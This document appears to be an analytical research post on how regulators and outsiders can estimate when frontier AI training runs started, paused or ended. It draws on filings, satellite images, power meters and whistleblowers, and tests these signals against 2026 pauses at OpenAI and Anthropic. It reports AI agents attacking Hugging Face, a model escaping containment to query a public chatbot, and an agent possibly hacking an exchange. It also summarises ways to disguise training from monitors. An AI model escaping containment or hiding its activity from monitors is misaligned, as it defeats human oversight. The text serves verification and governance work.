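Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, gave outsiders their first detailed view of its spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense rose to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) puts the second-quarter expense at $5.6 billion, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter.

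The extra $2.3 billion could reflect the start of a big run, or it could reflect the chips needed to serve more customers, since Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion between the same two quarters. The third quarter is equally ambiguous. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion alongside the short-term spending. A company might rent chips for a few months to train a model, or because demand has outgrown its long-term contracts.

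Separating research from inference helps, and Epoch AI has done this for three companies. Its figures for Anthropic come from press reports, and those for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies published when they listed their shares.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million |
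| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million |

R&D compute includes small experiments and failed runs as well as the training of released models. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, the 117-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 25,000 H100s would cost about $140 million. That is 2.5% of Anthropic's compute bill for the second quarter of 2026, far too little to pick out from the total.

It is also almost exactly what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in nine months. At that price and efficiency, MiniMax could not have trained a model with much more than 10²⁶ FLOP over the period, so small companies' accounts can give a useful upper bound on compute. They don't determine T, because the same money would pay for one 117-day run, four 29-day runs on the same chips, or hundreds of experiments.

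Spending is also a poor way to detect a pause. Tully reports that 70% of Anthropic's compute contracts, by value, are non-cancellable, so the company pays whether or not it uses the chips. A developer that owns its chips normally spreads their cost over several years, and that expense continues when the chips are idle.

The figures are also published late. Anthropic's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 became public on 26 October, almost seven months after the quarter ended. It had confidentially submitted a draft to the US securities regulator on 1 June. A company with listed shares must report every quarter, which shortens the delay but still gives only three-month totals.

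Other companies' filings can reveal more. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, none by Anthropic. SpaceX's filing, for example, disclosed a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. If such a contract has a start date, that date limits when a run could have started, just as a building's go-live date does.

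Companies can also remove details before publication. An earlier draft of SpaceX's filing gave the construction cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters as $2.7 million per megawatt, but the company deleted the figure.

### Hiring and staff moves

No published study appears to test whether job advertisements or team changes predict the start of a training run. A link is plausible, since developers need people to prepare the data and keep the cluster working. But the delay between hiring and training is long and varies a lot, because recruitment can take months and new staff may spend months more on preparation. Large developers also advertise for the same kinds of engineer all year round.

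If a training run starts one to twelve months after a job advertisement, an advertisement on 1 January would point to a start between 1 February and the following 1 January. That window is 11 months wide, almost twice the length of the longest pretraining run in the reference sample.

xAI's software rewrite is the nearest thing to a real example. Engineers who had worked on SpaceX's Starlink satellites and Starship rocket joined the project, which took six to eight months, according to 凤凰网. An outsider who noticed them moving might have guessed that a major run was about to start. In fact, Musk gave the rewrite as one reason for Grok 4.8's slow development, so the move would have been a better sign of delay.

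### Whistleblowers and leaks

An employee with access to the training logs can give the exact dates of the first and last steps and of any pauses. They can also say whether a restart used a checkpoint or random parameters, which no outside sensor can detect.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check that states are following rules on large-scale AI. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could start sooner than most technical methods because they need no new technology. They are unsure how effective the programmes would be, which depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

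A secret run is more likely to be reported if more people know about it. If each of n people has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 18% for 20 people and 87% for 200. The real chances are probably lower, because a developer hiding a run would choose people it trusted and watch them closely.

Wasil and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers for verified information, as the US securities regulator does. The regulator can award them 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and three people who exposed misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. Money may not be enough if a government can stop staff from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest interviewing staff regularly in person.

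Leaks to the press are even less predictable. Epoch AI has a training time for GPT-4 only because second-hand reports of it emerged. An inspection system cannot rely on leaks, and the absence of a leak is weak evidence that no run took place.

A leaked date can also be false, or refer to a different stage or model, so it needs checking against other evidence. For example, if somebody claimed that a run began in Meta's first building at Aiken in March 2026, Epoch AI's image showing the building still unfinished on 8 April would be a good reason to doubt it.

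## Combining the signals into a range for run length

The length of a run is the time between its start and end dates, both of which are unknown. Some evidence sets limits on those dates, since a run can't begin before its cluster works and pretraining can't end after the model's release. Other evidence, such as the lengths of past runs, only makes some dates more likely than others. The limits alone usually leave a wide range, which this second kind of evidence can narrow if we make assumptions about how developers behave.

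### Subtracting dates

Suppose a run started between dates s₁ and s₂ and ended between e₁ and e₂. Then

longest possible length = e₂ − s₁

shortest possible length = e₁ − s₂, or zero if that is negative

Medical researchers often work with dates like these. In an example from *From Risk Sets to Martingales* (2022), a patient tests negative at month 2 and positive at month 5, so the change happened sometime in between. Two satellite images of a data centre give the same kind of information about its go-live date.

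Suppose a developer trains one model on 25,000 H100s in a new building. An image from day 0 shows the building idle, and the next one, from day 60, shows it in operation. The developer releases the model on day 300. In the few known cases, pretraining ended about one to seven months before release, which puts the end between day 90 and day 270. The run can't have started before day 0, so pretraining lasted at most 270 days.

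The run must have lasted at least as long as the chips needed to do the computation. For example, if the developer has said that the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the run needed at least about 12 days at 40% utilisation. The length of time the chips were available doesn't raise this minimum, because they could have done other work for months before the run began.

Some of these limits are less certain than they appear. The model certainly existed on day 300, but the month allowed between pretraining and release is a judgement based on past cases, so the strict maximum for the run is 300 days.

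Go-live dates can also be uncertain. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, and waits longer if there is no sign of cooling or power equipment by then. Low-resolution images arrive about every three days, so they can date the roof closely. But if fitting out the building took only 120 days, the inferred go-live date would wrongly rule out a month of possible training. Companies also use "operational" to mean either that a site has begun to draw power or that its computing clusters have come online. An inferred go-live date should therefore make earlier starts less likely without excluding them.

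### Weighing the dates

The probabilistic method begins with a prior, which is how probable each start date and length seem before anyone looks at evidence about this particular run. Each signal then has a likelihood, the probability of seeing that signal if a given start and length are true. Multiplying them gives

P(s, T | evidence) ∝ P(s) × P(T) × L₁ × L₂ × …

where s is the start date, T is the length and each L is the likelihood of one signal. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results until they add up to 1.

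The reference range from past runs gives T a 10% chance of being less than 30 days, 40% of 30–90 days, 40% of 90–180 days and 10% of more than 180 days. The example spreads each share evenly over its band and stops at 270 days, close to the ceiling of about nine months that Epoch AI derives from economics. It also treats all start dates as equally likely, and does the same for all lags between 30 and 210 days. The building could have started operating on any day between the two images, so the chance that it was already operating rises steadily from zero on day 0 to 100% on day 60.

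In one possible history, the run starts on day 90 and lasts 60 days. In another, it starts on day 30 and lasts 150 days. The prior probability is 0.67% per day of length around 60 days and 0.44% around 150. The building was certainly working on day 90 but had only a 50% chance of working on day 30. The lag is plausible in both histories, so it doesn't favour either. The short history is therefore about three times as likely as the long one (0.67 / (0.44 × 0.5)).

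Repeating this for every pair of start and length, then adding up the pairs with the same length, gives a median of 70 days and an 80% range of 22 to 148 days. *Estimating the duration of RT-PCR positivity for SARS-CoV-2* (2025) similarly calculates, for each possible start day of an infection, the probability that the infection ended within the observed window, then adds up the results.

The new range is only 24 days narrower than the initial range of 30 to 180 days. It has mostly shifted toward shorter runs, because a short run has more possible start dates within the available window than a long one.

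That shift depends heavily on treating all start dates as equally likely. Idle chips are expensive, so a developer might build a cluster for one big run and start it as soon as the building works. If so, the median is 120 days and the range is 65 to 180. But a developer may instead use new chips for inference or small experiments first. Public evidence rarely shows which happened, so it is safer to calculate the range both ways.

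### How much each signal helps

Suppose the observer then finds three more pieces of evidence: a statement that training was under way on day 120, a statement that pretraining had finished by day 180, and an archived image showing the building still idle on day 30. The table adds the evidence in order. Each cell in the last two columns gives the median and the 80% range in days.

| Evidence added | Longest possible | Any start date equally likely | Run starts when the building does |
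|---|---|---|---|
| Reference range alone | No limit | 90 (30–180) | 90 (30–180) |
| Release date and typical lags | No limit | 90 (30–180) | 90 (30–180) |
| Go-live between days 0 and 60 | 270 | 70 (22–148) | 120 (65–180) |
| Training under way on day 120 | 270 | 104 (48–167) | 141 (89–197) |
| Pretraining finished by day 180 | 180 | 72 (37–117) | 118 (83–152) |
| Building still idle on day 30 | 150 | 66 (35–102) | 101 (76–130) |

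The release date indicates when the run ended but not how early it could have started, so it can't limit the estimate of the run's length without a go-live date to measure from.

The statement that training was under way mainly shifts the range towards longer runs, since a long run is more likely than a short one to include any given day. This evidence is weaker if the developer chose the day, because a company that always announces a run in its first week would do so whether the run was short or long.

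The most useful addition is the statement that pretraining had finished, which narrows the range by about 40 days in both columns. The archived image then narrows it by another 13 to 15 days, mostly by lowering the upper bound.

Taken together, the evidence supports a fair range of **35 to 130 days**, which covers both assumptions about the start. On 25,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, that is 3.0 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 117 days. The chance that the model passed it is about 3% if any start date was equally likely and about 27% if the run started with the building. A regulator with good public evidence could reasonably conclude that the model probably stayed below the threshold, but could not be certain.

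### Mistakes in the calculation

Putting each unknown date in the middle of its range can give a misleading run length. With the first three rows of evidence, the middle of the go-live gap is day 30 and the middle of the range for the end is day 180, which gives a length of 150 days. That is just above the 80% range for a run that could start on any date. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) advises against midpoints because they can bias the estimate. The bigger mistake here is to treat the opening of the building as the start of the run.

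Charniga and colleagues also warn about right truncation, which happens when a sample includes only cases that have already finished. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the estimated average time from infection to symptoms was 3.49 days before correcting for this and 4.69 days after. The same bias can affect a reference range for training runs. In December, a list of finished runs that began in October can't contain any that lasted more than about 90 days, so an observer who used it as the prior would underestimate how long runs last.

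Multiplying likelihoods is valid only if the signals are independent of one another. Suppose a news report is five times as likely to appear if the run has ended as if it hasn't. Starting from even odds, the report raises the probability that the run has ended to 83%. A second article based on the same interview should leave the probability at 83%, but an observer who multiplied by five again would get 96%.

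A false statement causes larger errors in the interval method than in the probabilistic one. If the statement about day 180 was about a different model, the maximum should be 270 days, not 180. The probabilistic method can allow for this possibility. Giving the statement a 10% chance of being irrelevant raises the probability that the model passed 10²⁶ FLOP only from 10% to 13%. Both figures leave out the archived image and treat all start dates as equally likely.

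### What a power meter adds, and what silence means

If a power meter could detect the rhythm of training as reliably as simulations suggest, most of this would be unnecessary. A few detections in a row would outweigh any reasonable prior and date the start of the run to within about half an hour.

A meter that shows no sign of training is harder to interpret if the developer may be hiding a run. Kimpson and colleagues tested their detector against eight simulated ways of disguising training. The most effective varied the amount of work in each training step so that the steps no longer repeated at a regular rate. This hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but the detector still flagged 87% of such runs over a full day.

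Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is using this disguise. One day without an alarm lowers that probability to about 12%. Further days without an alarm hardly lower it, because the test would probably never have flagged 25 of the 200 simulated runs, however long the monitoring continued. An observer who treated 30 quiet days as 30 independent pieces of evidence would therefore be far too confident that no training took place.

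In experiments with a 30-million-parameter model, disguised training took 93% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same result. If this held for large models, 10²⁶ FLOP of disguised training would achieve about as much as 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary training.

### Joining two runs, or splitting one

All these calculations assume that the observer is looking at one run. Suppose the 25,000 H100s train for 60 days, stop for 10 and train for another 60. Each 60-day period uses 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

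If the second period began from new random parameters, these are two runs and neither model reaches 10²⁶ FLOP. An observer who treats them as one 130-day run and multiplies that duration by the cluster's speed gets 1.11 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the true figure for either model. About 8% of that estimate comes from counting the 10-day stop as training.

If the second period resumed from a checkpoint, both periods trained one model, using 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. An observer who splits the run at the pause assigns 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to each half and misses that the model crossed the threshold. A regulator can therefore overlook a violation by splitting one run, or make a false accusation by joining two separate runs. Either mistake changes how much computing the observer assigns to each model, but not the total for the site.

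It is better to report both cases with their probabilities than to average them. With a 70% chance that the developer resumed from a checkpoint, the average for the final model is 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches neither case and is below the threshold even though the model probably passed it.

### One run on several sites

A developer can also split a run across sites. Microsoft announced on 12 November 2025 that it had connected its new Fairwater data centre near Atlanta to an earlier one in Wisconsin (*Infinite scale*, 2025). In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company's Alistair Speirs describes a network of sites working on a single training job.

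If two sites with 25,000 H100s each train one model together for 60 days, the total is 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and somebody watching only one site would estimate half of that. An analyst can correct for this by calculating each site's compute over the days it took part and adding the results.

Simultaneous changes are the best outside clue that two sites are working together. If both must finish each training step before either can continue, they should run at the same rhythm, and a breakdown at one should quickly stop the other. Suppose each site has five breakdowns a day, about as many as Reflection AI recorded for its Beam model. If the sites were unrelated, a stop at one would have about a 0.7% chance of falling within a minute of a stop at the other. Several matches in one day would therefore be strong evidence of a joint run.

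Unplanned stops are better evidence of a shared training run than planned ones, because a company may well switch all its sites to new work on the same morning even if they were running separate jobs. But a grid fault could interrupt both sites if they are in the same region. The method needs meter readings from each site, since satellite images taken weeks apart can't show whether two changes happened in the same minute. The signal would also be weaker if the sites trained separately and only occasionally combined their results.

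### One site with several jobs

Large sites often have more than one user. Epoch AI estimates that Fairwater Atlanta has the computing power of 769,000 H100s and says OpenAI and Microsoft probably both use it. It also says SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's page on Fairwater Atlanta lists only three high-resolution satellite images, the latest from 13 May 2026.

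An observer can easily mistake two overlapping runs for one. Suppose two developers each use half of the 25,000 H100s, one from day 1 to day 60 and the other from day 41 to day 120. The detector described by Kimpson and colleagues follows one cadence at a time, so it could report continuous training from day 1 to day 120. An observer who assumed one run on the whole cluster would calculate 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the two runs actually used 2.6 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A sudden change of cadence after day 60 would be a reason to suspect a second run, though a developer can also alter a run's cadence by changing its batch size.

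### A cap that needs no dates

An observer who can't separate the runs can still put a limit on all of them. No run can use more computing than the whole site could perform in the period. If capacity changes over time,

cap = N₁ × F × U × t₁ + N₂ × F × U × t₂ + …

where each N is the number of chips during a period of length t. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) calls the total a customer's "compute budget". A customer can spend it on one large run or many small ones, so it is an upper bound on any single job. When a site grows between two satellite images, the observer should use the later capacity for the whole gap, or the cap might be too low.

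A cap should also use the highest plausible speed instead of a typical one. In 300 days, 25,000 H100s could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation in the 16-bit format, or 7.7 × 10²⁶ at 60% in the 8-bit format. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but by the compute identity about 38,000 would be enough at that utilisation in the 16-bit format. A cloud company that watched only customers with at least 60,000 chips would therefore miss some who could cross the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

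The cap is enough for a regulator when it falls below the legal threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁷ FLOP, the regulator could clear this site for the full 300 days without knowing when any run began or ended. This works only if the training started during that period, since a developer could bring in a checkpoint trained earlier. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, the regulator could use the same calculation to clear only sites with fewer than about 3,200 H100s.

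The cap is nearly useless for the largest sites. Fairwater Atlanta could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two days at 40% utilisation in the 8-bit format, so almost any period would be long enough to exceed the threshold. The cap can also be far above the compute a developer uses for a released model. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion R&D compute spending in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models.

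Subtracting verified work from the cap can tighten it, but both figures must count operations the same way. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP might involve 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose the cap is 2.6 × 10²⁶ and inspectors have verified 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of permitted training. That leaves 1.4 × 10²⁶, enough for a forbidden run. If the permitted training needed 50% more operations than declared, only 0.8 × 10²⁶ is left, which isn't enough.

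Energy readings don't reliably close this gap. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues compared a job that did only its declared work with one that did the same work plus hidden work and used the same total energy. The hidden work reached 41% of what the chip could have done at full speed in the declared format.

A cap also applies only to the sites it includes. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Baker and colleagues therefore treat accounting for known data centres and ruling out hidden ones as separate tasks.

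A regulator could avoid having to date a training run by limiting computing speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that an agreement can set its threshold in FLOP per second instead of total FLOP. To keep any unmonitored cluster from reaching 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, even at 60% utilisation in the 8-bit format, the limit would have to be the speed of about 2,700 H100s, which draw less than 4 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, so inspectors would need another way to find smaller clusters that broke the limit.

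## A test: the pauses and delays announced in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced twice that they had stopped or postponed some training. These announcements are a useful test of the outside signals because the companies revealed roughly what stopped and when. The signals do badly because developers can give idle chips other work, so most public evidence would look much the same whether or not a company had done what it announced. Only someone with access to the company's logs could properly confirm a stop.

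### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI's first pause followed an attack by hundreds of its AI agents on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in RL on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, puts the pause in late July.

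In its research clusters, OpenAI also stopped running frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each job separately. On 18 August, many jobs involving the unreleased GPT-6 Astra were still paused, and the company's largest planned RL run was on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune (2026). So the same announcement covered a two-week pause, a gradual restart with no clear end, and a delay.

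Anthropic disclosed a similar pause about two weeks later. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic was insisting its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. If the pause began soon after the incidents, it was still under way or had only just ended by then. Anyone who inferred uninterrupted training from the company's public position would probably have been wrong.

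On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, going by the dates in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the pause also covered running those models with tools. OpenAI could still train less capable models.

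Anthropic's second stop was a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced on 30 November that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's parameters, and denied that any incident had prompted it. The delay does not affect the Claude models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Smaller internal research continues, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026).

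| Stop | What it covered | What it left out | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks from late July | RL on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, products | 18 August, after the pause |
| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | Training of unreleased models | Some of its training, not described in detail | Around 1 September, after the pause |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Less capable models | 25 September, during the pause |
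| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller research, current models | 30 November, during the delay |

### Even the dates are unclear

The public learned of the two summer pauses only after they had ended, apart from a partial disclosure about OpenAI. On 10 August, Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) mentioned that the company had halted some "internal activities". An outsider checking either pause would therefore have needed old satellite images or stored meter readings.

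They would also have needed to know which days to check. If OpenAI's first pause started between 21 and 31 July and lasted 14 days, it ended between 4 and 14 August. Only the days from 31 July to 4 August are certain to fall within it. Evidence of RL on 10 August would not disprove the pause, because it might have ended by then.

Sources disagree about when the September pause began. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to halt training hours after a disclosure on 25 September, which would make the pause six days instead of eleven. Most likely, OpenAI stopped on the 20th and announced it on the 25th. Kahn quotes an OpenAI employee, Micah Carroll, saying around then that inference for the most capable models "remains stopped", which fits the earlier date.

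The company knows the timing much more precisely. According to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI said the model involved in that pause would not resume training, and that the company planned a fresh run with better alignment. That model's run therefore ended on 20 September, and any training that started after 1 October belonged to a different run. If "fresh" meant starting from random parameters, the new run was entirely separate. If OpenAI went back to an existing base model and repeated the RL, the two runs share their pretraining. An observer who saw training stop and restart would naturally mistake the two runs for a single interrupted one.

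### What each signal should show

A signal can help confirm a stop only if it would probably look different had the company lied. Most of the public signals are weak by that standard.

| Signal | If the stop was real | If it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Usually a working building, because the chips do other jobs | A working building |
| Power meter during an RL pause | Perhaps a change in load, but no reliable sign of RL stopping | The usual mixed load |
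| Power meter during a pretraining delay | No long, steady rhythm from a new large run | A new rhythm lasting for weeks |
| Release dates | The next model may come out later than planned | No delay, but outsiders rarely know the plan |
| Company accounts | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Staff moves | People leave training teams | They may leave anyway |
| Training logs | No steps of the paused run between the two dates | Steps with dates inside the pause |

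Satellite images can also miss a short pause. If an observer gets one usable image of a site every 30 days, the chance that an image falls within the September pause is 37%, and for a 14-day pause it is 47%. With 90 days between images, as at Meta's Huntsville site, the chances drop to 12% and 16%.

Even a well-timed image would rarely help. Suppose an observer gives even odds that a company has paused. If a paused site has a 95% chance of looking busy and an unpaused one has a 99% chance, seeing a busy site lowers the probability of a pause only from 50% to 49%. Seeing a cold building would raise it to 83%, but on these assumptions that would happen in only 5% of real pauses.

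OpenAI had a use for spare chips in September. Nine days before the second pause, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because customers' use of Astra was straining its computing capacity. If the pause freed chips for customers, OpenAI might have eased that restriction. This would be weak public evidence, since OpenAI could also have eased it after adding capacity or seeing demand fall. Freed chips might also have gone to safety research instead, since Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had moved resources towards safety work in August.

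A power meter would do better, but both of OpenAI's pauses involved RL, which is harder to recognise from power data than pretraining. OpenAI didn't say in its August statement that pretraining had stopped, so a clear pretraining rhythm in early August would have been consistent with that statement. In late September, the same rhythm would have shown that OpenAI was training some model, but not whether it was one of the "most capable".

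After the restart, an observer could also mistake the same training for a larger run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. If power rises in proportion, RL that drew 10 megawatts for generating answers before the pause might draw 12 afterwards.

Even a short pause, if undetected, can substantially inflate a compute estimate. On the 25,000 H100s from earlier examples, counting a 14-day pause as training would add 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the EU's threshold.

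### A delay leaves only an absence

If an observer has recorded a run's rhythm for a month, and that rhythm disappears for 11 days and then returns at the same rate, that would be decent evidence of a pause. A delayed start is harder to detect because there is no earlier rhythm to compare against. The observer can only report that nothing resembling the run has appeared yet, and even that means little unless they are monitoring every site the company could use.

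A delay is also measured against a plan that only the company knows. Even perfect monitoring of all Anthropic's chips couldn't show that it had intended to start in November. Amodei describes the delay from November to January as "at least six weeks". Those months allow a delay of up to 13 weeks, from 1 November to 31 January. If the delay is exactly six weeks, the original start was between 20 and 30 November and the new one is between 1 and 11 January.

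This is the basis of the best public objection to the announcement. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant paragraph of the essay, and a commenter there asks whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. That is quite possible. Going by the figures in gw's post on OpenAI, an ordinary gap between large pretraining runs would last one to three months, so six weeks would be normal. Those figures are guesses about a different company, but they show why a gap in pretraining isn't by itself evidence of restraint.

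Later release dates probably won't settle the question either. If pretraining takes 90 days and ends one to seven months before release, a run that starts on 1 January should lead to a release between 1 May and 1 November 2027. If Anthropic had secretly started on 20 November, the release would fall between 18 March and 18 September. Any release between 1 May and 18 September fits both start dates.

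A real delay to the start might hardly delay the model, particularly if Anthropic installs more chips while it waits. A 90-day run starting on 20 November would end on 18 February, but Anthropic could start on 1 January and still finish that day if it used about 1.9 times as many chips. So even a release in early April, which would look suspicious, could have an innocent explanation.

Amodei argues that six weeks is very substantial when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His argument depends on the finish date also moving by six weeks, but the announcement gives only the start date. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic may also extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

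### Checks from outside and inside

The detailed press accounts of these stops rely on the companies' own statements about what stopped and when. The closest thing to an independent check came from the agents' activity on the internet. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about this.

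If Transluce is right, the traces show a model running just before the pause, and they fit a stop on the 20th. Similar traces from 27 September would have cast serious doubt on OpenAI's account. But this method works only when a model escapes its test environment or has permission to use the internet, so outsiders will find less of this evidence when a developer's security is better.

Anthropic's staff moves give its announcement some support. Amodei said that the company had moved dozens of technical staff in recent months, mainly from RL, pretraining and inference, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post considers these moves a real sacrifice that makes the delay more than a gesture.

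I would give them some weight as evidence that Anthropic is putting less effort into building models, but very little for dating a run. Outsiders can't easily tell how many people remain on the pretraining team, or whether the run needed those who left. Even if they were moved in November, the run could still have started on schedule.

The moves may matter more because of what the people who moved know. Another commenter expects that somebody would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover. Not everyone who changed teams would know the start date, but Anthropic staff have resigned over safety and criticised the company in public, so whistleblowing is a more realistic check there than at many companies.

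Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. In September, Nolan had described both companies as apparently competing to look attentive to safety while they prepared to sell shares. The statements may still be true, but these reports are a reason not to treat them as admissions against the companies' interests.

Inside access would be far better. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. An evaluator who could see the job schedules and logs for every cluster could confirm that no pretraining run for the next model began before January. If Anthropic wrote down its original plan for November, the evaluator might also be able to check that, which no sensor could do.

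For RL, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run. If those documents carried dates, an auditor could compare them with the logs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wants something more regular than such one-off decisions, and told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing".

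### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also introducing a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to improve future models, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more powerful model could help build the next one. The aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

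Any such rule needs a date on which the wait begins. AiSeek says the wait follows a model's training, but training could be said to end on any of several dates. In the hypothetical run from earlier, pretraining ended on day 100, mid-training on day 125 and RL on day 170, and the model was released on day 200.

| Clock starts at the end of | 14-day wait ends | 60-day wait ends | 90-day wait ends |
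|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Day 114 | Day 160 | Day 190 |
| Mid-training | Day 139 | Day 185 | Day 215 |
| RL | Day 184 | Day 230 | Day 260 |

If the clock starts when pretraining ends, the 14 days are over before RL begins on day 131. Staff could then use each RL checkpoint as soon as it appeared, so the wait would never apply to the model's most useful abilities. Starting the clock at the end of RL makes much more sense. Even then, the rule has to specify whether staff may use checkpoints before day 170, since one from day 165 would probably be almost as capable as the finished model.

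Updates cause another problem. Suppose the developer gives the model ten more days of RL after day 170. If that restarts the clock, the wait ends on day 194 instead of day 184, and a developer that updates its models every week could never use the latest version. If small updates don't restart it, a developer can make a large improvement through a series of small ones. One solution is to restart the clock only when an update improves capability by more than an agreed amount, but the rule would then depend on a capability test as well as a date.

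In this example, the longer waits would also extend past the release. Customers, including rival AI companies, could use the model from day 200, while the developer's own researchers would have to wait until day 230 or 260. To prevent this, a law would have to restrict those customers too or delay the release.

Outsiders have little chance of checking the 14-day version. They would need to know when RL ended and when staff first used the model for research, and that use is ordinary inference inside the company. An embedded evaluator could check both dates against training and access logs, but only after agreeing with Anthropic on which event counts as the end of RL.
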